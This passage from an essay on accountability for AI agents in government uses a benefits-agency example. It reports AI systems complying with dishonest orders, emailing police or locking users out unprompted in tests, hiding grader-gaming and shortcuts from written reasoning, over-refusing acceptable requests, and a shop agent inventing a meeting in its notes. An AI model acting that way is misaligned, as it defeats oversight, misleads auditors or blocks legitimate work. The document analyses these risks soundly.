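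The power to stop the agent has to be usable in practice. If the supervisor switches off all twenty agents, 1,200 cases a day pile up, so she will hesitate to do it on a suspicion. She needs a way to stop only some of their work, such as decisions to end payments, and enough human staff to handle urgent cases in the meantime. Her managers also have to accept that she will sometimes stop the agents when nothing is wrong. IMDA usefully adds that the system should by default refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it.

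The supervisor's responsibility also needs limits, because nobody can answer for everything about an AI agent. The accounting firm PwC's Singapore office, another of IMDA's case studies, divides responsibility for a system that drafts internal reports. A named owner answers for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper oversight. Technical staff answer for its design and for changes to the model, and the specialists who use its drafts are responsible for checking them. This division protects each of them from blame for things they could not control. It can also recreate the problem of many hands if an error falls outside everyone's assigned duties, because each person can then show that it wasn't hers.

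British financial firms have a partial remedy for this. Many of them must keep a map of their managers' responsibilities, which lets the regulator look for gaps before anything goes wrong. A benefits agency could keep a similar map for its agents. The supervisor would answer for reading every decision to end payments and reporting any pattern she found. The head of technology would answer for testing each new version of the model. The chief executive would answer for the decision to give one supervisor twenty agents.

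## Refusing unlawful orders and reporting wrongdoing

A supervisor is supposed to catch an AI agent's mistakes, but sometimes the wrongdoing starts with the person giving the orders. In the earlier benefits example, the manager wants to clear a backlog and orders everyone to stop asking for missing medical evidence. A human caseworker might refuse, resign or tell an auditor, and the manager has to consider that before she gives the order. If AI agents do the reviews, she only has to change a line in their instructions. Whether they refuse depends mostly on how the provider trained the model.

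### Why subordinates can say no

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that under American law, a person acting as someone else's agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and is personally liable if she breaks the law, even on her principal's orders.

Under section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their acts. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with her superior, and then with the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, and responsibility for it passes to that superior. The confirmation must be in writing if she asks. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if she can see that it is a crime or a regulatory offence.

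Since 2017, a statute has protected American federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, though O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how far civil servants' right to refuse extends. Lawyers have stricter duties under the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid them to help a client commit a crime or fraud. A junior lawyer can rely on a supervisor's instructions only if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question.

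Auditors and compliance officers sometimes have to report as well as refuse. Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the company's board, which then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must resign or send the report to the Commission. In Britain, a bank's anti-money-laundering officer who suspects a customer and doesn't report the suspicion can go to prison for up to five years.

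Professionals such as compliance officers can resist a superior because they owe duties to somebody else, such as a court, a regulator or the public. The threat of punishment also helps them, because a compliance officer who tells her chief executive that she could go to prison for staying silent has an excuse he can't easily argue with.

Refusing an order or reporting wrongdoing doesn't always stop the act. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. But the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. In the Robodebt scheme, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns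 to the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme ran for another two years. She later told the Royal Commission what she had seen.

An AI agent given an unlawful order has no duties of its own that conflict with the order and nothing to lose by obeying. It can still refuse if its training leads it to, which raises the question of how often agents refuse.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, from 13 experiments. Most used a standard test of honesty in which participants roll a die in private and earn as many US cents as the number they report, so reporting a six every time pays best. Each participant had ten rolls to report.

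In the first main study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways, and the method made a large difference.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose an example dataset to train the machine | about 50% |
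| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to write an obviously dishonest rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6".

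In another study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and paid 975 others to act as the human agents. They found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, while most of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The result held when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other.

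They then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the fully dishonest instructions in this game. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% across the two games.

Warnings helped, but general ones helped least. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, had more effect than a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A benefits agency can't write such a specific ban for every possible abuse, and the manager who wants the abuse would be writing the instructions.

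All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The findings about the people giving instructions should stay relevant for longer, and they are more worrying for institutions. Agents may skip the evidence without the manager ordering it. If she tells each of them to close 80 reviews a day, they may discover that asking for letters takes too long, whereas a human caseworker with the same target would know which rule he was breaking to meet it.

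### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. They argue that an agent that is perfectly loyal to its principal will break the law whenever this helps the principal, unless somebody has designed it not to. They call such an agent an "AI henchman". A henchman obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble, so it would keep to the speed limit while transporting drugs. It would also be a better accomplice than most people, because it has no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence and its owner can erase its memory.

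Some writers expect demand for AI "henchmen", agents that would carry out unlawful orders, and Köbis and colleagues have some evidence for this. In a supplementary study, people chose between agents based on how the agents had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The next premise is that AI systems can work out what the law requires. Language models can read statutes directly, whereas earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate them into code, which is hopeless for a word like "reasonable". In 2023, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly in 82% of cases on one benchmark, but models recalled the right rule only 59% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that this is now the easiest premise to accept.

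O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on an agent that can understand them and act on them. They would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties and whose acts the law treats as their own, but not legal persons, which also have rights. The law already separates rights from duties for babies, who have many rights and almost no duties. The obvious precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a better analogue in Spanish law.

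If an airline's chatbot had a duty of care, its bad advice could count as a wrong, and a court could hold the airline liable for it even if the airline had been careful and had tested the chatbot thoroughly.

The remaining premise is that liability after the event is too weak, especially in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. But he can't sue an AI warden, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff relied on the forged note and the state is immune, so he receives no compensation.

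The law uses more than lawsuits to control companies and governments. It grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who knowingly make a company break the law breach their duty to the company. Likewise, O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI agents out of certain government roles unless the agents were first shown to follow the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that this check should cover how an agent responds when told to break the law.

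O'Keefe and colleagues worry most that AI agents could help a would-be dictator. He needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that follow unlawful orders would remove that obstacle. Schmitz and Bryson have a similar worry about a bureaucracy staffed by copies of one model, but they would keep humans in the chain of responsibility, while O'Keefe and colleagues would also design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders.

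The argument is strong on preventing harm but weaker on redress for victims. An AI warden that refuses to forge the note saves the prisoner's sight. If the design fails and the AI forges the note, making it a legal actor probably doesn't help the prisoner, because it still isn't a person under the statute and has no money. He would need a separate law that makes the state pay.

### Unclear law and mistaken refusals

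O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, not every law, and would let an agent take some legal risks. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's 2022 introduction to the idea, objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That depends on whose preferences it follows, since the manager with the backlog prefers not to ask for the letters.

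A harder problem is that people often disagree about what the law is. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder uses AI agents instead of staff. One agent collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of service, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. Kolt points out that such agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. But a good lawyer might need a week to work out which. It took four years and a court case for the government to concede that Robodebt's method was unlawful.

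The German procedure for human officials would work well here. An AI agent that doubted whether the order to stop asking for evidence was lawful could hold off on carrying it out and ask a named official above the manager to confirm it. If the official confirmed the order, the agent would comply unless the act was plainly a crime. This wouldn't always protect the claimant, but it would give her lawyer the name of someone who had considered the objection and overruled it.

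Mistaken refusals are a problem even when the law is clear. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, which refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused, but also 15% to 29% of acceptable ones. Test requests of this kind tend to look suspicious, so the rate of mistaken refusals in ordinary office work would be much lower, but even a low rate can cause trouble. Suppose one order in a thousand is unlawful, and an agent refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will refuse 90 correctly and 999 by mistake. More than nine in ten refusals will be wrong, and the staff will soon learn to override them without reading the reasons.

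The damage also depends on what the agent refuses to do. If it wrongly refuses to end someone's payments, the agency loses a little money while a human checks, but if it wrongly refuses to make a payment, the claimant may be unable to pay her rent. An agency could therefore let its agents refuse freely when an order would harm a claimant, and require them to report other doubts to a person while they keep working.

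Refusals would also give providers a good deal of power. An agency with 5,000 caseworkers will usually carry out an order that most people think is lawful, even if a few object. If the agency uses one model for everything, the provider's view of the law may decide whether the order takes effect. A government could find that an update had made the model refuse to apply its new benefit rules in every office. A provider could also weaken its models' refusals to win a government contract, and the public might never know.

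O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law is a more legitimate standard than a company's own values, because legislatures made it. They are right, but someone still has to interpret the law for the model, and at present the company does. Publishing the rules for refusals would help, as would requiring agents to follow a court's ruling once there is one.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any given set of constraints. An agent that refuses every illegal order in testing may still obey one hidden in a long task six months later. An agency that dismissed its human caseworkers because an agent had passed a test would be taking a large risk.

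### Putting human control first

O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about an obedient agent with a bad principal. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft in September 2026, addresses the opposite danger, an agent that people can't stop. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires Microsoft's own models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it to train models, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), and it asked the public for comments.

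There is a good case for this order of priorities. An agent's legal judgement will sometimes be wrong, and people can't correct the error if the agent resists being switched off because it judges the law to be on its side. The same model may also be making the same error in every office in the country. An official who misuses an obedient agent can at least be dismissed or taken to court.

An agent can refuse an unlawful order and still accept shutdown. It does both if it declines to skip the evidence, explains why, and lets the manager switch it off. Richardson did much the same when he refused to dismiss Cox and then resigned. Microsoft's rule about failing a task similarly implies that an agent that can't lawfully close 80 reviews a day should report that it missed the target.

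Putting the law first conflicts with putting human control first when the law requires somebody to act. Suppose a court orders the agency to keep paying 400 claimants until their appeals are over, and the manager switches off the agent that makes the payments. An agent designed to put the law first might try to keep running, while one designed to put human control first would stop, and the claimants would go unpaid. The second design still seems better, because the court can punish the manager and a human can take over the payments. But the agency then needs an employee who knows about the court order and can make the payments.

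Refusing unlawful orders also conflicts with accepting human control when someone wants to change the agent. A manager who can't get an agent to skip the evidence can rewrite its instructions or ask for a more compliant model. She could do this in an afternoon without anyone noticing, whereas Nixon had to get past two officials in public. An agent that accepts human control won't resist the change, so the protection has to come from outside the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that only law-following agents be allowed to hold sensitive government jobs. If a role has that requirement, replacing its agent with one that would break the law on command is itself unlawful, and a human technician asked to make the switch has grounds to refuse.

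"Human control" also doesn't specify which human should be in control. An agent that carries out a manager's unlawful orders is still fully under human control. If the manager tells the agent to delete a file and an inspector tells it to keep the file, a rule that humans come first doesn't determine whom it should obey. The agent has to know which of them has legal authority over it.

### Should an agent report its own deployer?

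If an AI agent refuses an unlawful order, the agency can still find someone else to carry it out. Reporting the order to an outside body can help claimants far more than refusing, but it can also do far more damage if the report is wrong.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had access to an organisation's systems, was told to act boldly, and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out or emailed the press and the police. The case was made up, and an agent at work could just as easily act on forged documents that somebody had planted to harm a rival.

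The two laboratories with the clearest published positions, Anthropic and OpenAI, have for now decided against letting their models report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once an agent has tried everything else. But it tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. It acknowledges that this falls short of what an exemplary human professional might do. By late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets the rules for its models' behaviour, listed whistleblowing as an example of a goal that a model must not adopt for itself. Both companies let their models refuse to take part in wrongdoing.

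This caution is justified at present, mainly because of scale. A human whistleblower usually risks her career, so she tends to be fairly sure before she speaks, but an AI agent faces no such risk. If agents around the world carried out a billion tasks a day and wrongly reported one in a million, the authorities would receive a thousand false accusations daily. Each report might also contain private information, such as a claimant's medical history, that the agent had no right to send.

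An agent that is banned from unauthorised reporting can still report through channels its institution or the law has set up. A bank can have an agent flag suspicious payments to a human officer, who decides which ones to report to the authorities and faces prison if she ignores a real case. The benefits agency could require its agents to send every refusal to an internal auditor, and a legislature could require that an ombudsman get a copy. The agent would then follow a rule that people had made in advance, and wouldn't have to judge for itself whether to expose its employer.

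The agency must not let the manager who gave the order control where these reports go. If she can edit the agent's instructions, she can probably delete the one to copy the auditor. The system should therefore send refusals directly to the auditor, who should ask why when an office that used to send ten a week suddenly sends none.

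## Records, explanations and identity over time

Auditors and tribunals usually examine a decision months or years after it was made. When a human official made it, they can rely on him still being the same person, a fact so ordinary that few rules mention it. A tribunal can summon him even if he has changed jobs or retired. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt, for example, questioned former ministers and officials. A lawyer can compare his evidence with what he told colleagues at the time. A warning from his managers affects his later work, and they can trace complaints from different claimants back to him.

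A human caseworker's memory is less useful than it seems. A caseworker who closes eight reviews a day will close about 3,000 in 18 months and probably won't remember any particular one. People also explain their own choices badly. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. But a human witness can at least describe his habits, which are more or less the ones that produced the decision.

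An AI agent in the same post breaks this continuity in several ways. The provider can update the model or withdraw it. The agent's memory between sessions consists of stored notes, which anyone with access can edit. Several hundred copies may be working at once, so "the agent" that handled a case may be one of hundreds of sessions that never communicated with each other. Other agencies may also use the same model for quite different posts.

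### Eighteen months and two models later

Suppose the woman whose disability payments stopped gets her hearing 18 months after the decision. The agent ran on the provider's version A when it ended her payments. The provider replaced A with B six months after the decision, and B with C fourteen months after it. The agency kept the agent's name and mailbox throughout. If the tribunal asks the agent why it didn't request the missing medical evidence, the answer will come from version C, which never handled the case. Version C can read the file and write a fluent first-person explanation, but that explanation will be a guess about another system's behaviour.

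The agency therefore has to reconstruct the decision from records, and it needs at least six kinds.

| Record | What it would show in her case | How the agency might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version A made the decision | The log contains only a product name that covers A, B and C |
| Instructions | Whether the agent had orders to ask for evidence, and whether it also had a daily target | Staff overwrite the old text when they edit it |
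| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent could send letters or search other claimants' files | The access list shows only today's settings |
| Inputs, including stored notes | Her neurologist's letter was not in her file that day | Someone moves the letter to the right file, which then looks as if it was always complete |
| Actions | The agent ended the payments without sending a request | The system deletes old logs automatically |
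| Approvals | Who approved the decision, and how long she spent on it | The system records approval by "supervisor", without a name |

Some organisations will need another document to make sense of the approvals. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney recommends that investment firms record which AI systems may make decisions, who reviews and approves their output, and how the firm documents this. The benefits agency would have to keep old editions of such a register, because the current one would describe version C's powers.

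The law may not require the agency to keep its records long enough. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In this case, that minimum would have run out a year before the hearing. Data protection law favours early deletion because the logs are full of medical information. A sensible rule would require the agency to keep them until the last date for an appeal, and longer if someone appeals.

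If the agency has all six records and the provider still has version A, the agency can rerun the decision. Suppose it gives A the same file 200 times, and A fails to ask for the evidence in 30 of the runs. The failure is then common enough that other claimants have probably suffered from it. The agency can also remove the daily target from the instructions and repeat the test. If A now fails only twice, the target was very likely part of the cause.

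Such a replay can't show why A failed to ask that morning. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the replay measures only how A tends to behave. It also can't recover anything that nobody recorded, such as what the manager told a technician over the phone before he changed the instructions. If the provider has deleted A or refuses to run it, the agency has only documents. The agency should negotiate access to old versions before it gives an agent the post.

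### Actions and reasons

The systems around the agent log its actions. The mail server records that no letter went out, and the payment system records when the payments stopped. The model generates the agent's account of its reasons. A log can be incomplete or forged, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how well a model can report its own workings.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written for a hearing, because the model produced it at the time and may have used it to reach the decision. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed.

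*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write in order to carry out its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information from human readers in its choice of words. Each calls for a different test. Researchers can plant a cue and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it, alter some of the steps and see whether the answer gets worse, or reword the reasoning and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

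In an early study, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites another Anthropic study, which traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given. *One Faithful Pass* compares such reasoning to a press release issued after the decision.

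Those models are old, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of their later training. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have also improved in its more powerful models. But they also report that OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning than its predecessors could.

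akulakov, in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, describes a striking case from a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. They found Claude Mythos Preview working out what an automated grader was likely to check, while its written reasoning contained nothing of the kind.

Google's disclosure of October 2026 shows how a developer can cause the problem by accident. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became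 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was not part of any production model, but the same thing could happen whenever someone trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good in an audit, and offices that punish people for admitting mistakes get similar results.

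Sometimes the reasoning is misleading only because the reader doesn't know what the task was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. When Claude Sonnet was given documents it was inclined to oppose, it argued in about 65% of its reasoning chains that the document was misinformation, and then departed from it. This looks like a responsible safety check to a reader who doesn't have the original instructions and so can't see that the model replaced its task with a different one. The agency should therefore store the reasoning and the instructions together.

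A tribunal could treat written reasoning much as it treats a statement from a witness with something to hide. If version A's reasoning includes a statement that asking for letters would make the agent miss its daily target, that statement is damaging to the agency and probably true. If the reasoning leaves out the target, the omission proves very little, and the 200 replays are a better test. In either case, the notice may satisfy a legal duty to give reasons.

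The agency may not have the full reasoning. Developers are reluctant to share it, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models, and customers often see only a summary. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. A tribunal's expert would be a good candidate.

### The same mistake in every office

Human caseworkers make different mistakes, which helps protect claimants. Suppose 2% of an agency's caseworkers wrongly think that a letter from a foreign doctor doesn't count as medical evidence. A claimant with such a letter has a 2% chance of being assigned one of them. If she asks for a second look and another caseworker takes it, the chance that both make this mistake is about one in 2,500. But if one model with the same fault decides every case, every claimant with such a letter loses, and loses again if a second copy of the model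 reviews the decision.

The agency could use another provider's model for the reviews, but this helps less than it should because different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A human reviewer also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones as the model under review.

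One advantage of shared faults is that a correction also reaches every office at once. To benefit from this, the agency must learn about the fault and be able to find every decision that version A made. If a pension fund that uses the same model discovers the problem with foreign letters, the fund has no obligation to tell the benefits agency, and they may not know that they use the same model. Identity systems for AI agents could show them that they do.

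### Giving an agent an identity

An identity system starts with an identifier, but it is difficult to decide what that identifier should identify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same version tag and hash of their model weights (a short code computed from the numbers that make up the model), so neither the tag nor the hash can be used to distinguish them.

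Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's session with a system. Instances of one model can behave differently because their instructions differ or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would link a unique identifier to information such as the instance's instructions, its memory, past incidents, and any instances that it created or that created it. The incidents could concern that instance alone or every instance of a version, which is what the pension fund and the agency would need. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads an inspector to that aircraft's maintenance history.

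When an agent holds a standing role, records need to identify more than the session. An agent that reviews disability cases may run thousands of sessions in a week. The notice to the claimant should therefore carry a number for the role as well as one for the session, and the session's record should name the model version. The claimant's lawyer could then ask for everything the agent in that role did that month, or everything a particular model version did.

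The next step is a registry where other people can look up an identifier. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public page listing at least its name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and the works it has contributed to.

Estonia wants to do something similar for business and government. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for official "AI ID codes" (Estonian government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). Liina Vahtras, managing director of e-Residency, the Estonian programme that gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity, later proposed a registration framework for AI agents in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026). Vahtras argues that businesses need the framework to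 close an accountability gap before they come to rely on agents.

Estonia's plan also includes delegated credentials, which let an agent use other systems on someone's behalf within set limits. The owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or completing transactions up to a certain sum. Many people now give an agent their own password, so the agent can do everything they can, and the log records its actions under their name.

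In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a standards initiative for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. The paper's questions included how to keep a tamper-proof log of an agent's actions and intent, and how to trace each action back to a human's authorisation. The evidence on written reasoning suggests that intent will be much harder to log than actions.

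An identifier is useful only if people can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Digital signatures can deal with forged IDs, but preventing misuse of a genuine one also requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends.

The last step links the agent to someone who can answer for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its keeper. The name need not be public, but a court could obtain it when necessary. In the paper's example of a company run by agents, at least one human can answer for each agent's actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking each action to the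 agent's user, developer and deployer. In the benefits case, this would lead the claimant to the provider as well as the agency.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so. If the manager in the benefits agency had no power to waive the evidence rule, a valid credential would still record that the agent was acting with permission. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to one or more legal persons. Software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority.

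That scheme is ambitious, and it would miss agents that nobody registers. Blycha and colleagues themselves believe that most organisations have staff who use agents without approval. They want organisations to admit only registered agents, whereas Chan and colleagues in 2024 recommended limited experiments and would still have let agents without IDs use online services. Chan and colleagues' more cautious approach seems right for the open internet, since a compulsory registry would burden a great many harmless agents. But an institution controls appointments to its own standing roles. The benefits agency can refuse to connect any agent to its payment system until the agent has a number and a named owner, without waiting for a national registry.

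### Months in one job

Most tests of AI agents end within hours, so they reveal little about an agent that stays in a post. The best-known exception began in March 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in realistic businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read, so the agent kept notes. People talked the agent into giving generous discounts. After a customer questioned the discounts, the agent announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

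At the end of March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it wrote to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The notes would have misled an investigator who relied on them about both the meeting and the reason for the agent's behavior.

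The shop did much better after Anthropic moved it to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and its money-losing weeks largely ended. The newer models were only part of the reason. Anthropic also gave the agent better tools and made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

Andon Labs has also tested agents in a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. In the original results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. But the model's worst run ended with $476. Models often went wrong after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and many never recovered. These failures didn't coincide with when the model's working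 memory filled up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them.

Current models are far more capable, and the dollar figures no longer mean much. The spread between runs still matters, because identical copies with the same instructions got very different results. An agency that tests a model before appointing it learns how copies of that model usually behave, but it also has to keep watching the copy in the post, which may have misread something since it started.

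### Handing over the post

Institutions have long replaced the person in a post while keeping the post. When an American official who is party to a federal lawsuit in an official capacity leaves office, Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure automatically substitutes the successor. The case continues, and the court can still call the predecessor as a witness. The outgoing official also leaves files and a list of unfinished business. For a few months the successor can phone the predecessor to ask, for example, why a claimant's case has been open for so long.

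An agent's model can be updated without anyone recording the date. An agency would do better to treat the update as the arrival of a new official. It should record the date, list the open cases and any promises the old version made to claimants, and keep what it needs to run the old version again.

The agency can also arrange a handover that would be too expensive with people. For a month, the old and new versions of the agent could both review every case, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. If the agency handles 1,200 cases a day and the versions disagree on 3% of them, a human would need to examine 36 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, that is 12 hours of work, or one and a half full-time staff. This won't reveal faults that both versions share, so the agency should include some old cases in which a tribunal has already found a mistake.

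A new model may receive the old version's notes as its own memory, including any account of a meeting that never happened, whereas a human successor reads her predecessor's notes as another person's opinion and may doubt them. The agency should mark each note with its date and the version that wrote it, and have the new version check important notes against the log before acting on them.

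## Sanctions, deterrence and compensation

Suppose the benefits agency's records prove that a daily target made its AI agent stop asking for missing medical evidence, and that 200 people wrongly lost their payments. If a human caseworker had done this, the agency might have dismissed him. Dismissing him would deter his colleagues, express blame for wronging the claimants, and keep him away from their files. It wouldn't compensate the claimants, so the agency would also owe them the money they lost. An agency can correct or withdraw an AI agent, but the agent has no salary, licence or liberty to lose, and deterrence, blame, removal and compensation each need a different substitute.

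### Correcting, withdrawing and deterring

Deterrence works through the threat of punishment. A caseworker who has seen a colleague fired for skipping evidence will take more care without being punished herself. Retraining an AI agent changes its behaviour only after the harm, and does not change another provider's agent. Developers can train an agent to respond to penalties, but Schmitz and Bryson objected that anyone with access can undo that training. The threat therefore has to apply to people, such as the manager who set the target or the engineers who trained the model.

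That is partly an improvement, because the manager had more influence over the 200 decisions than any caseworker would have had. But in a public agency, taxpayers pay the arrears, and the manager may even have met her budget by causing them. Unless her pay or post depends on the error rate, a court order against the agency will hardly deter her.

A benefits agency can switch off an unfit AI agent without a notice period, but a pension fund may go on using the same model version, and the provider may sell a closely related model under a new name. An order barring a human only has to cover one person, as when a Securities and Exchange Commission judge barred Raymond Lucia from the investment industry. To keep an unfit model out, a regulator would have to ban that version from a type of role and make the provider show that any successor correctly handles the cases the banned version got wrong.

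The AI agent does best on correction, because the agency can test the repair. It can give the repaired agent the same 200 files and count how often the agent now asks for the evidence. The agency has no comparable way to check a caseworker's promise to be more careful.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Taking someone's umbrella is theft only if the taker is dishonest, so it isn't theft if she thinks the umbrella is hers. Depending on the crime, the prosecution may have to prove that the defendant intended the result, knew of certain facts, or recklessly took a risk she was aware of.

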